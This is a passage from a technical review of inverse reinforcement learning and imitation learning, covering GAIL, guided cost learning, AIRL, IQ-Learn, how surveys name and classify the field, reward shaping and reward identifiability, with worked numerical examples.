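Learning from so few demonstrations also took a large amount of practice. On HalfCheetah the learner was given 200 state-action pairs from the expert and generated 25 million of its own, about as many as it took to train the expert from the true cost. A physical robot acting 20 times a second would have to run continuously for two weeks to generate that many. Ho and Ermon suggested starting from a cloned policy to shorten the training.

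### Why the discriminator is not a lasting reward

GAIL does train its policy on a cost, log D, so it may seem to have recovered an objective after all. But the best discriminator is

D(x, u) = ρ_π(x, u) / (ρ_π(x, u) + ρ_E(x, u)),

which depends on the learner as well as the expert. When the cleaning robot splits its time evenly, D is 0.45 in the kitchen and 0.56 in the study. The kitchen is cheaper by 0.20, and reinforcement learning moves the robot towards it. Once the robot reaches 60 per cent, D is one half in both rooms and the costs are equal. A new robot trained on that final discriminator would have no reason to prefer either room.

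With an entropy bonus, the learned cost keeps a trace of the expert's preference, because the robot does not match the expert exactly. If entropy had a weight of 0.1, the robot would choose the kitchen 58 per cent of the time, and the kitchen's cost would stay 0.03 lower. Ho and Ermon used no bonus except on Reacher. Osa and colleagues say that GAIL cannot be fully classed as inverse reinforcement learning, since it does not recover the reward function, and *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) points out that Ho and Ermon did not analyse the learned reward.

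### Guided cost learning

In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) set out to recover a cost function on real robots. They used the maximum entropy model, in which a trajectory ζ with cost c(ζ) has probability exp(−c(ζ))/Z. Z is the sum of exp(−c(ζ)) over every possible trajectory, and nobody can calculate it for a robot arm with unknown dynamics.

Z, the sum of exp(−c(ζ)) over all trajectories ζ, where c(ζ) is a trajectory's cost, can be estimated from samples. If a controller produces trajectory ζ with probability q(ζ), then the average of exp(−c(ζ))/q(ζ) over many runs approaches Z. The estimate is poor when the controller rarely produces the low-cost trajectories that make up most of the sum. It is exact when q is proportional to exp(−c), because every run then gives Z. The soft-optimal controller for the current cost has this distribution, so it is the best controller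 for estimating Z.

Guided cost learning improves the cost and the controller together. The robot runs its controller, and the algorithm updates the cost using all the runs so far. A version of the linear-quadratic regulator then improves the controller, using linear models fitted to the latest runs. The cost changes after each modest improvement in the controller, whereas earlier methods solved a whole forward problem for every trial cost.

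Finn and colleagues used a neural network as the cost function, and a neural network can fit a few demonstrations in many useless ways. To limit this, they added one penalty for abrupt changes in the slope of the cost along a trajectory, and another for demonstrations in which the cost doesn't fall steadily as the robot nears its goal.

They taught a PR2 robot two tasks by guiding its arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations. In the first, the robot slid a plate into a dish rack. Their hand-written cost function for this task had produced motions violent enough to crack a plate. In the second, the robot poured almonds into a cup that it could locate only by camera.

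| | Plate in rack | Pouring almonds |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier sampling method | 0% | 10% |
| Guided cost learning, controller trained along with the cost | 100% | 84.7% |
| Guided cost learning, new controller trained on the finished cost | 100% | 34% |

The plate cost worked for new rack positions. The pouring cost usually did not work for new cup positions unless the robot kept adjusting it while practising there. Finn and colleagues concluded that for hard tasks a designer can keep the controller and discard the cost. The method was built to recover an objective, but in those cases it is most useful for imitation.

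### A discriminator that keeps the cost

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that guided cost learning is itself a form of adversarial training. An energy-based model gives each item a probability proportional to the exponential of minus its energy. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is the case in which the items are trajectories and the energy is the cost. If the generator's own probability q(ζ) is available, the discriminator can take the form

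D(ζ) = (exp(−c(ζ))/Z) / (exp(−c(ζ))/Z + q(ζ)),

where D is now the probability that the trajectory came from the expert. Training this D as an ordinary classifier gives the same estimate of Z and the same gradient for c as guided cost learning. The generator's loss works out as its expected cost minus its entropy, plus a constant, which is the soft-optimal control problem.

With this form, the cost can still be recovered when the learner matches the expert perfectly. Each of the cleaning robot's choices can be treated as a one-step trajectory. When the learner chooses the kitchen 60 per cent of the time, as the expert does, D is again one half. Since q = 0.6 for the kitchen, exp(−c)/Z must also be 0.6, so the kitchen's cost is still lower by 0.41. The formula supplies the learner's distribution, so the network has to represent the expert's whole distribution, whereas GAIL's discriminator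 has to represent only the difference between the two. Fu and colleagues developed this idea into a practical method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), with rewards meant to remain useful when the dynamics change.

### Which part of the match matters?

By 2019 adversarial methods were beating cloning by wide margins when demonstrations were few. The reason was not obvious, because a perfect cloner and a perfect adversarial learner would both learn the expert's policy. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) compared the methods by describing each as minimising a divergence, in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*. Several use the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q), the average of log(P/Q) over draws from P.

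| Method | What it minimises |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | KL(π_E‖π) on the expert's states |
| DAgger | KL(π_E‖π) on states collected from all the policies so far |
| GAIL | Jensen-Shannon divergence between occupancy measures, minus an entropy bonus |
| AIRL | KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) |
| FAIRL, their new variant | KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π) |

Cloning differs from AIRL in comparing only actions and in averaging over the expert's behaviour rather than the learner's. The second difference matters when the learner cannot reproduce everything the expert does. Suppose pilots pass a tree on the left half the time and on the right the other half, but the learner can represent only a single bell curve of steering angles. KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π) is large if the learner leaves out something the expert does, so the best curve covers both sides and is centred on the tree. KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) is instead large if the learner does something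 the expert never does, so the best curve lies on one side. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, recommend minimising KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) for this reason, and argue that both cloning and GAIL often steer between the expert's alternatives.

FAIRL separates the two explanations, because its objective is cloning's plus one term:

KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π) = KL between the distributions of states + cloning's loss.

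Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that AIRL outperforms cloning mostly because it matches the expert's states. The direction of the divergence does not explain the gain, since FAIRL uses the same direction as cloning but scored about as well as AIRL. With four demonstrations on Ant, cloning scored 82, AIRL 6,024 and FAIRL 6,607. On HalfCheetah the scores were −62, 8,043 and 7,924, and the other two tasks showed the same pattern.

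Each expert had a single style, so the experiment does not test the problem in the tree example. AIRL and FAIRL also practiced in the environment, while cloning did not. A learner needs such practice, or a model of the environment, to measure its own distribution of states, so the comparison shows the combined benefit of practice and of matching the expert's distribution.

The same technique works without an expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues drew target distributions by hand and trained policies to match them. One of these policies made a simulated robot push a block all around a chosen region of a table.

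### What the learner compares, and where

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, classify the methods by the averages, or moments, that the learner tries to match. They describe each method as a game in which an imagined opponent looks for the function whose average differs most between learner and expert. If the learner keeps that difference below ε per step, its total shortfall relative to the expert over T steps has an upper bound that depends on the kind of function being compared.

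| What the learner matches | What it needs | Worst-case shortfall | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, each policy on its own states | Practice in the environment | Order of εT | GAIL, maximum entropy methods, maximum margin planning |
| Action values, on the expert's states | Recordings only | Order of εT² | Behavioural cloning |
| Action values, on the learner's states | Practice and an expert to question | Order of εHT | DAgger |

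H is the cost of repairing one mistake, as in the earlier bound for DAgger.

The road along a ledge shows why the first two rows differ. Let T be 100 and ε be 0.001. A learner that falls at the first step spends the rest of the run at the bottom, where the expert never goes. A comparison of rewards includes all of that time, so the learner can fall in only about one run in a thousand if the average difference is to stay at 0.001. Its expected loss is then 0.1. A comparison on the expert's states includes only the one bad action at the top, averaged over 100 steps, so the learner can fall in one run in ten with the same average difference. Its expected loss is then 10.

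Reward matching has the better guarantee but requires a harder search. In a task that branches two ways at each of 20 steps, a reward matcher may have to choose among about a million complete paths, whereas a method that works on fixed states has two options at each of 20 points, or 40 in all. Every method also has to work to keep ε small. Swamy and colleagues show that where mistakes are irreversible, holding ε constant as the task lengthens can require an error rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

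### IQ-Learn: one function in place of two

Adversarial methods are hard to train because the policy and the discriminator keep changing in response to each other. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the contest by learning a single action-value function Q. The soft-optimality equations that Rust and Ziebart used to go from a reward to a policy also work in reverse. Any Q determines the value V(x) = log Σᵤ exp Q(x, u) and a policy, as before, and it also determines the reward for which that policy is soft-optimal:

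r(x, u) = Q(x, u) − γ E[V(x′)].

The search over policies and rewards becomes a search over Q:

maximise E_expert[ r − βr² ] − (1 − γ) E[V(x₀)],

where x₀ is the starting state, β sets the strength of the regulariser, and the first average is over the expert's occupancy measure, scaled to add up to 1. With finite sets of states and actions the objective is concave in Q, so it has no false peaks. The squared penalty corresponds to measuring closeness by the χ² divergence. Limiting the range of the reward gives the total variation distance instead, and requiring it to change smoothly gives the Wasserstein distance.

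The penalty also distinguishes IQ-Learn from behavioural cloning. Averaged over the expert's visits, V(x) − γV(x′) telescopes to (1 − γ) times the value of the starting state. If β is zero, the objective therefore reduces to the average of Q − V, which equals log π(u | x), and maximising it is behavioural cloning with log loss. If β is above zero, the learner must also keep r small along the expert's path. Since r contains the value of the next state, the dynamics then affect the answer.

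Given one demonstration on each of five simulated bodies, IQ-Learn scored between 93 and 100 per cent of the expert's total, while GAIL ranged from 92 per cent on Hopper to 4 per cent on Humanoid. Given 20 demonstrations of each of three Atari games, IQ-Learn reached the expert's level on Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout, while GAIL stayed near random play. The Wasserstein version of IQ-Learn was harder to stabilise on complex tasks. With continuous actions, the sum in V is impractical to compute, so a second network has to approximate the policy.

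On Hopper, the recovered rewards correlated at 0.99 with the true ones. That result holds for the dynamics on which the learner trained. Suppose Q is 2 for turning right, γ is 0.9 and the turn leads to a state with value 1.5. The implied reward is 2 − 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.65. If someone rearranges the building so that the same turn leads to a state with value 0.5, the formula gives 1.55, although the expert's preferences have not changed. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence rules out a simple transfer of the reward.

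### Controlling the size of each reward update

In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) showed that IQ-Learn and several other non-adversarial methods maximise the likelihood of the expert's actions, some with added penalties. The methods that store an explicit reward alternate one round of policy improvement with one gradient step on the reward. This avoids adversarial training, but a step of the wrong size can still make the fit worse.

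In the cleaning robot example, the rewards start out equal, so the robot is in the kitchen half the time and the average log-likelihood of the expert's choices is −0.693. The gradient points towards a higher reward for the kitchen. Raising that reward by 0.4 improves the log-likelihood to −0.673, almost the best possible, but raising it by 2 lowers the log-likelihood to −0.927.

Chen and colleagues' remedy, trust region reward optimisation, replaces the likelihood with a lower bound that equals it at the current reward. Any change that raises the bound above that point must raise the likelihood too. In the example the curvature of the log-likelihood is never steeper than −1/4, so a change of d in the kitchen's reward gives at least

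−0.693 + 0.1d − d²/8.

This is greatest at d = 0.4, and every step between 0 and 0.8 is sure to help. Chen and colleagues use the size of the change in the reward to derive a bound for general decision processes. They describe it as the first formal stability guarantee for inverse reinforcement learning.

The guarantee assumes that the learner can compute the exact soft-optimal policy for each reward, but a neural network only approximates that policy. Their practical algorithm, PIRO, uses adaptive step sizes instead of the very small ones the theory requires. They report that it trained more stably than existing methods and matched or exceeded the best of them at recovering rewards and imitating experts. The tests covered simulated locomotion and robotics, and a task that models real animal behaviour. They chose to learn an explicit reward rather than a Q-function because a Q-function mixes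 the expert's preferences with the dynamics.

### What the equivalence assumes

Ho and Ermon's proof covers finite sets of states and actions and assumes the expert's occupancy measure is known. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), which studies imitation among several agents, restates the result for a cost that can be any function of state and action. In practice, a learner has only a sample of the expert's behaviour, networks of limited size and a training procedure that may stop short of the optimum. Methods with the same ideal solution can therefore produce very different policies, as cloning and FAIRL did on Ant.

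Matching also requires the learner's own occupancy measure, and therefore a model or practice in the environment.

The theorem also assumes that the inverse step and the forward step use the same dynamics. Suppose the cleaning robot moves to a house where a sticking door blocks half its attempts to enter the kitchen, leaving it in the study. The recovered reward is still 0.41 higher in the kitchen than in the study, but each attempt now gains only half of that on average. The soft-optimal robot tries the door 55 per cent of the time and spends about 28 per cent of its time in the kitchen. A robot that matches the expert's time in each room as closely as it can, with no entropy bonus, tries the door every time and spends 50 per cent of its time in the kitchen.

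Both robots behaved identically in the old house. In the new one, the first is right if the expert mildly preferred the kitchen and chose somewhat at random, while the second is right if the expert deliberately divided its time because the kitchen needed more cleaning. The demonstrations from the old house fit both explanations.

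## How reviews from 2015 to 2026 divide the field

Researchers who estimate objectives and researchers who copy experts often use the same algorithms, but reviewers disagree about what to call the methods and which of them includes the others.

### One field with two branches

Ab Azar, Shahmansoorian and Davoudi (2020), in *From inverse optimal control to inverse reinforcement learning*, treat inverse optimal control as the whole field. They describe it as a theory for inverse problems in control systems, robotics, machine learning and optimisation. In their view, earlier researchers had produced a handful of methods but no comprehensive way of classifying them. They give a general formulation that covers both inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning, then arrange the methods in a hierarchy with two main classes: classic inverse optimal control, which engineers typically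 formulate for control systems, and inverse reinforcement learning, the modern version for machine-learning problems. They include learning from demonstration, imitation learning and behavioural cloning as related concepts rather than further classes.

A shared formulation is easy to justify, since Kalman's problem and Ng and Russell's have the same structure. Ab Azar and colleagues also discuss a common list of difficulties: ill-posedness, non-convexity, the availability of data, non-linearity, complexity and dimensionality, feature selection and generalisability. Several of these occur in both branches. A problem is ill-posed if, for instance, it has more than one answer. The cart controller is optimal under infinitely many quadratic costs, and the walker might like or dislike the middle of three rooms. Non-convexity can leave a search stuck in a local minimum, both when an engineer fits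 cost weights to a recorded walk and when a roboticist trains a neural network as a cost function.

Feature selection was already a problem in 1965, when a cost function with no products of different state variables could make a sensible human operator appear to prefer larger errors. In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiments, the learner could match a driver's style only on the 15 features they had chosen.

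The boundary between the two branches is less clear than what they have in common. "Modern" can't just mean recent, since Yu and Ni published new work on a classic problem, the inverse linear-quadratic regulator, in 2026. A method's name doesn't reliably indicate its branch either. In a 2025 paper on inverse optimal control, Yu and colleagues cite a paper on inverse reinforcement learning with static output feedback, in which a controller multiplies its measurements by fixed gains. The cited paper is about classic control, but its name puts it in the modern branch. Economics has no obvious place in either branch, although Rust's 1987 estimator is equivalent to a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning.

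### Inverse optimal control or inverse reinforcement learning?

In 2015, Bagnell argued for using the older name, inverse optimal control, throughout, on the grounds that an inverse method should be named after the problem it inverts. Optimal control starts from a known plant, whereas reinforcement learning treats the plant as unknown. Inferring the reward from an expert's behavior on a known plant therefore inverts optimal control, so Bagnell finds the newer name, inverse reinforcement learning, "somewhat misleading". Bagnell also wanted to keep the connection with Kalman's work.

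The early papers support this argument. Ng and Russell gave their learner the transition probabilities, and so did Abbeel and Ng, yet both pairs called the task inverse reinforcement learning. But later authors also used the older name, inverse optimal control, when the dynamics were unknown. In 2016, Finn and colleagues used it for guided cost learning, which handles unknown dynamics, and treated the two names as synonyms. Asl, Le and Uchibe also treat them as synonyms in *Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2026). One version of their algorithm needs no model. It estimates some of the cost parameters from the expert's control policy and others from the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, and it solves a forward problem only once, at the start.

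Examples now exist of every combination of name and dynamics:

| Name the authors use | Learner knows the dynamics | Learner does not know the dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse optimal control | Johnson and colleagues | Finn and colleagues; Asl and colleagues |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Ng and Russell; Abbeel and Ng | Nguyen and Dao's data-driven versions |

In *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, Adams, Cody and Beling (2022) propose a different rule, that inverse reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process and inverse optimal control assumes a state-space model. They say this makes inverse optimal control essentially a continuous version of inverse reinforcement learning. This rule also has exceptions, such as a method that Dvijotham and Todorov called inverse optimal control although it is based on Markov decision processes.

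Adams and colleagues put more weight on a historical difference. They describe early inverse optimal control as the design method, which starts from a Lyapunov function and is mainly concerned with stability, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's demonstrations and is concerned with optimality. They think the two subjects merged after 2012, when Aghasadeghi and colleagues brought observed trajectories into the control-theoretic method, and they regard the names as "essentially interchangeable" from then on.

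The merger did happen, but before 2012. Obermayer and Muckler were calculating cost functions from models of human operators in 1965, and Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey used Kalman's term for a machine-learning method in 2010. From early on, control theorists used the inverse problem both to explain an operator's behavior and to design controllers, but only the first use merged with inverse reinforcement learning. A search for "inverse optimal control" today still returns design papers that involve no expert.

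Some reviewers still treat inverse reinforcement learning and inverse optimal control as different things. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* covers methods that infer the constraints an expert respects, and contrasts them with each of the two.

### A definition that reverses Kalman's

Arora and Doshi distinguish inverse optimal control from inverse reinforcement learning in a way that conflicts with Kalman's usage. They say that both methods take trajectories of states and actions as input, but that inverse optimal control learns a function from the observed agent's states to its actions, which need not involve the hidden reward. They kept this claim in the 2021 journal version of their survey.

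Kalman started with the function from states to actions and worked out the cost. In the scalar example, he would start with the gain of 3 and find that q/r = 3. Under Arora and Doshi's definition, inverse optimal control would instead start with records of deviations and actions and find the gain of 3, as behavioural cloning does.

Control engineers do not generally use the term "inverse optimal control" in Arora and Doshi's sense. Johnson and colleagues divide learning from demonstration into methods that learn a map from states to actions, by classification or regression, and methods that learn a cost function. Their own inverse optimal control methods are of the second kind. They also say that people often use inverse optimal control to solve the wider problem of learning from demonstration, where the final product is a control policy. Arora and Doshi may have had that policy in mind,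 but their wording leaves out the cost function that inverse optimal control uses to obtain it.

The disagreement is about a word, but it affects which methods readers learn about. Arora and Doshi's survey excludes inverse optimal control, along with behavioural cloning and other imitation methods. Someone who relied on it to find ways of estimating a cost could miss work from control theory, such as the residual methods. The robotics textbook by Gammelli and colleagues cites the same survey when it describes inverse reinforcement learning and inverse optimal control as two names for one approach.

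### Is recovering a reward a form of imitation?

Gammelli and colleagues treat the whole field as imitation learning, with behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning as its two main strategies. Osa and colleagues also place reward recovery inside imitation learning. Ab Azar and colleagues instead put the inverse problem at the centre and imitation beside it.

The roboticists' arrangement makes sense for building a working robot. Bagnell notes that a learned policy that doesn't use the robot's planning software often produces short-sighted behavior. Learning the planner's cost function from demonstrations, as Ratliff and colleagues did, lets the robot imitate a person while planning far ahead.

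But people also recover rewards for purposes other than imitation. Arora and Doshi describe a self-driving car that, when merging into motorway traffic, could use a model of nearby drivers' preferences to predict what they will do. In another application, a learner works out the preferences and route of guards on patrol so that it can get past them.

Adams and colleagues classify algorithms by their goal. The goal of inverse reinforcement learning is to recover the expert's reward, and the goal of apprenticeship learning is to find a policy that mimics the expert's. Any inverse reinforcement learning algorithm can also be used for apprenticeship learning, because the learner can then optimise the reward it has found. But some apprenticeship learning algorithms, such as a classifier that predicts the expert's actions, never produce a reward.

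Reviewers find this distinction hard to apply. GAIL trains a policy to match the expert's occupancy measure, a goal that should make it apprenticeship learning, yet Adams and colleagues list it among inverse reinforcement learning algorithms. Osa and colleagues would not fully class it as inverse reinforcement learning. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) treats methods that match occupancy measures as imitation learning. They are all classifying the same kind of computation, and the duality that Ho and Ermon proved between recovering a reward and matching behaviour helps explain why it is hard to classify.

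The textbook's chapter on imitation also includes methods that use rewards. They belong to a group called reinforcement learning via supervised learning, which extends cloning to demonstrations of mixed quality. The simplest method ranks recorded runs by total reward and clones only the best. Another weights each action according to how much better it is than the average action in that state. A third trains the policy to produce whatever total reward or final state the user requests. The first two need the recorded rewards, as does the third when the user requests a total reward. In these cases, cloning takes reward information as an input, whereas inverse reinforcement learning has to estimate it.

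### When the aim is to understand the expert

Lin, Kulic and colleagues (2021), in *Objective learning from human demonstrations*, avoid the dispute over names by reviewing work from both control and machine learning as "objective learning". They write for researchers in fields such as biomechanics and neuroscience, who want to infer people's intentions from their movements. They sort algorithms by four criteria:

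- what the algorithm assumes about the structure of the objective
- how it measures the fit between the objective and the demonstrations
- what it assumes about the agent and its environment
- what kind of demonstrations it uses

These criteria separate methods that share a name and bring together methods from different fields. Parsapour (2023), in *Understanding Feedforward–Feedback Controller Components in Human Movement*, a thesis by one of Lin's co-authors, states the common problem as a formula:

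choose the objective J that maximises Σ S(ζ̂, ζ).

The sum runs over the demonstrations ζ. The trajectory ζ̂ is optimal under J, and S measures its similarity to the demonstration. If S is the negative squared distance between the trajectories, the formula describes the bilevel method. If S compares feature totals, the formula describes something close to Abbeel and Ng's method. The residual method fits the formula less well, because it never calculates ζ̂.

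Parsapour also wanted to know how people control their movements. A person may plan a movement in advance (feedforward control) or correct it as it happens (feedback control), and most earlier studies of human movement had assumed only feedforward control. Parsapour recorded people squatting, sometimes giving them a brief push with a stick, and used inverse optimal control to help separate the planned part of the movement from the corrections. Parsapour suggests that this information could be useful in physical therapy and sports medicine, though a robot that only has to copy the squat may not need it.

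Jarrett and colleagues question whether the objective is the right thing to estimate. They distinguish three aims: replicating an expert's actions (imitation learning), matching the expert's returns (apprenticeship learning), and producing an understandable description of imperfect behaviour (their own method). They argue that most work on inverse reinforcement learning uses the reward mainly as a mathematical step towards mimicking the expert.

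In their framework, a planner turns parameters into behaviour, and an inverse planner works back from observed behaviour to the parameters. These can include the expert's preferences, beliefs about the environment and limits on processing information. The analyst fixes some of the parameters in advance, and the inverse planner estimates the rest. If the analyst fixes everything except the preferences, the result is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

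The analyst can also fix the preferences and estimate something else. In the scalar example, suppose a supervisor has decided that the correct ratio of costs is q/r = 6, and the expert uses a gain of 3. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the value of a that the expert seems to believe in:

a = (k² − q/r) / (2k) = (9 − 6)/6 = 0.5.

The true value is 1, so the expert acts as if uncontrolled deviations grew half as fast as they really do. Ordinary inverse optimal control assumes the expert knows the plant, so it would return q/r = 3. The analyst cannot tell from the gain alone whether the expert has different preferences or a mistaken belief.

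The detailed version by Jarrett and colleagues has three parameters for the limits of rationality. Flexibility is how far the expert will depart from a default policy, such as a clinical guideline, to get a better result. Optimism is how far the expert's beliefs lean towards favourable outcomes. Adaptivity is how readily those beliefs change with new evidence. The temperature in the noisy scalar example is the inverse of flexibility when the default policy is to choose at random.

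Jarrett and colleagues use medical diagnosis as their example because practice varies between regions and institutions. An analyst might want to compare how aggressively two doctors act, which is hard to infer from a reward function alone. The researchers claim only that a doctor behaves as if the parameters were true, not that the parameters describe what happens in the doctor's brain. That description also depends on what the analyst chose to hold fixed.

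### Comparing the accounts

The table shows what the main terms mean in each account. It omits Ab Azar and colleagues' two branches because they differ by field, and knowing the field does not answer any of the four questions. For example, control engineers work both with and without models.

| Account and term | What is observed | Are the dynamics known? | What is returned | What counts as success |
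|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagnell: inverse optimal control | Demonstrations | Yes | A cost for a planner | Planned behaviour mimics the teacher's |
| Gammelli and colleagues: inverse reinforcement learning or inverse optimal control | Demonstrations or a policy | Not necessarily | A reward, then a policy | The reward explains the expert's behaviour and the policy reproduces it |
| Adams and colleagues: inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations | Yes, in the basic problem | A reward | It is the expert's reward |
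| Adams and colleagues: apprenticeship learning | Demonstrations | Not necessarily, but they must not change | A policy | It mimics the expert's policy |
| Adams and colleagues: early inverse optimal control | No expert; the designer supplies a Lyapunov function | Yes | A cost | The controlled plant is stable |
| Arora and Doshi: inverse reinforcement learning | Trajectories or a policy | Yes, in the classical version | A reward | Its policy does well under the expert's true reward |
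| Arora and Doshi: inverse optimal control | Trajectories | Not part of the definition | A map from states to actions | The learner can imitate the expert or reason about it |
| Lin and colleagues: objective learning | Human demonstrations | Depends on the algorithm | An objective | It fits the demonstrations by a chosen measure |
| Jarrett and colleagues: inverse decision modelling | Behaviour | The expert's beliefs about them may be wrong | Whichever parameters the analyst left open | A person can understand the description |

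Bagnell's dispute is about terminology, because he could adopt the newer name without changing anything else in the first row. Arora and Doshi's conflict with Kalman is also about terminology, since it would disappear if Arora and Doshi called their second method behavioural cloning. The design method has no expert, so it addresses a different problem whatever it is called.

The disagreement about what counts as success is also about which problem to solve. Arora and Doshi discuss three measures. Comparing the learned reward with the true one can mislead, because rescaling a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, while a small difference in the reward can sometimes change the policy greatly. Comparing policies can also mislead, because a single wrong action may ruin the task. The third, inverse learning error, is the difference in value between the expert's policy and the learned policy,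 both calculated with the expert's true reward.

The three measures can give very different verdicts on one learner. Suppose the scalar expert has q = 3, r = 1 and a gain of 3, and the learner overestimates the gain as 3.3. The formula then gives q/r = 4.29, which is 43 per cent too high. The gain itself is 10 per cent too high. Starting from x = 1, the learner's controller has a true cost of

(3 + 3.3²) / (2 × 2.3) = 3.02,

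compared with 3 for the expert, an increase of less than 1 per cent. An engineer who wants a controller would probably accept this result. A biologist who wants to know how the expert weighs error against effort should not.

Adams and colleagues reach a similar division when they sort applications by why people want the reward: to mimic the expert, to interact better with other systems, or to learn about the system under study.

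Bagnell traces many of the difficulties in combining learning with control to different standards for a good controller. Control theorists often require a controller to work for every possible input, while statisticians aim for good performance on average.

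## From 1999 to 2026: proofs of what behaviour can reveal about an objective

The scalar learner predicted the expert's gain on a new plant only because it had assumed the right form of cost. Other costs explained the same behaviour but led to different gains on the new plant. Since 1999, researchers have worked out which objectives are consistent with each kind of behaviour, and what further evidence or assumptions would narrow the choice.

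### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked how a designer can change a reward without changing the best policy. Designers often add small bonuses to help a reinforcement learner find a distant goal, but these can change which policy is best. A robot that earns a point for every step towards a door, and loses nothing for stepping away, may score more by walking back and forth than by leaving.

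Their solution is to choose a potential Φ, which can be any function of the state, and add the discounted change in it:

R′(x, u, x′) = R(x, u, x′) + γΦ(x′) − Φ(x).

Over a long run the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state. Every policy's total from that state changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, can make a different policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the dynamics.

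An inverse learner cannot detect shaping, because the expert behaves identically with and without it.

### The cloning loss is a shaped cost

As the noisy version of the scalar example showed, the expert's objective and the cloning objective can differ only by shaping. Without the noise, the potential is 3x², and adding its rate of change to the cost gives

3x² + u² + 6x(x + u) = (u + 3x)².

The right-hand side is the squared error that behavioural cloning minimises when the expert uses u = −3x. For this plant, the expert's cost and the cloning loss therefore rank all runs that settle at zero in the same order.

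The potential 3x² is also the expert's remaining cost, so the shaped cost of an action measures how much worse that action is than the expert's.

If a rises to 4, the two costs no longer have the same optimal gain. The best gain is about 8.36 under the original cost, but it is still the clone's unstable gain of 3 under the shaped cost. If the designer also requires stability, the best gain under the shaped cost is 5. Starting from x = 1, the expert's original cost is 14 with that gain, compared with 8.36 with the best one.

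Other potentials give other costs. Shaping with cx² produces

(3 + 2c)x² + 2cxu + u²,

and for every c the best stabilising gain at a = 1 is 3. The cost is never negative when c lies between −1 and 3. At a = 4, the best stabilising gain is

k = 4 + √(19 − 6c),

which ranges from 9 at c = −1 down to 5 at c = 3. Even a learner that fixes the weight on effort and considers only nonnegative quadratic costs can conclude no more than that the new gain lies between 5 and 9. Excluding products of state and action selects c = 0 and a gain of 8.36. Recovering an objective helps with transfer only if that choice, or whatever rule replaces it, picks the right member of the set.

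### One policy leaves a free function of the state

For experts who choose with some randomness, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described the whole set of possible rewards. They assume a soft-optimal expert, finitely many states and actions, and an analyst who knows the dynamics, the discount factor, the temperature and the expert's exact policy. With the temperature set to 1, the soft-optimality equations rearrange into

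R(x, u) = log π(u | x) + V(x) − γ E[V(x′)].

The policy determines the first term but not V. Cao and colleagues proved that substituting any function V gives the only reward that has V as its value function and π as its soft-optimal policy. Setting V to zero gives the log-policy reward described earlier.

With 10 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 50 numbers. The policy supplies only four independent probabilities per state, or 40 numbers, which leaves 10 undetermined, one for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. It adds that behaviour reveals nothing about rewards for events that have no chance of occurring.

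In the cleaning example, suppose that the expert picks the kitchen for its next step with probability 0.6, whichever room it is in, and that γ = 0.9. Perhaps choosing the kitchen earns 0.41 more than choosing the study. Or perhaps the choice itself earns nothing, but every step that begins in the kitchen earns an extra 0.45, which is worth 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.41 at the time of the choice. If c is the premium for choosing the kitchen and e the premium for being there, the policy gives one equation in two unknowns:

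c + γe = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

A second discount factor gives another equation. An expert with the same reward and γ = 0.5 would still choose the kitchen 60 per cent of the time if the reward depended only on the choice, but only 56 per cent if it depended only on being in the kitchen.

Cao and colleagues proved the general result that if two experts have sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors, then either no reward explains both policies or exactly one does, up to an added constant. "Sufficiently different" means that only constant shaping produces the same change in reward in both settings. For the scalar expert, observing the gain on a second plant would be enough. At a = 4, a gain of 8.36 would show that c is 0, and a gain of 7.61 would show that c is 1.

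They tested this on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. Six runs of their fitting program, given only the policy for γ = 0.95, reproduced that policy almost perfectly but recovered the wrong reward. With the policy for γ = 0.25 added, the program recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

The two settings must differ enough to produce a measurable difference in behaviour. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the kitchen's share under the second explanation of the cleaning expert changes only from 60 to 59.9 per cent, which a modest sample could not detect. The analyst must also know both discount factors and be sure that the two experts want the same thing, and these conditions are hard to meet in a study of people.

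A deadline can provide the variety with a single expert. On the cleaning expert's last move, being in the kitchen afterwards is worth nothing, so that move reveals only c, while earlier moves reveal c + γe. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this works in general: the reward must stay the same over time, the analyst must know any reward given at the end, and the expert must be able to visit the states in enough different patterns. In a deterministic environment where the expert can stay at its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, a deadline of d + 1 steps is long enough.

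*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that linearly independent transition matrices across the observed environments guarantee transfer even when the reward is not fully identified.

### Choosing one reward by assumption

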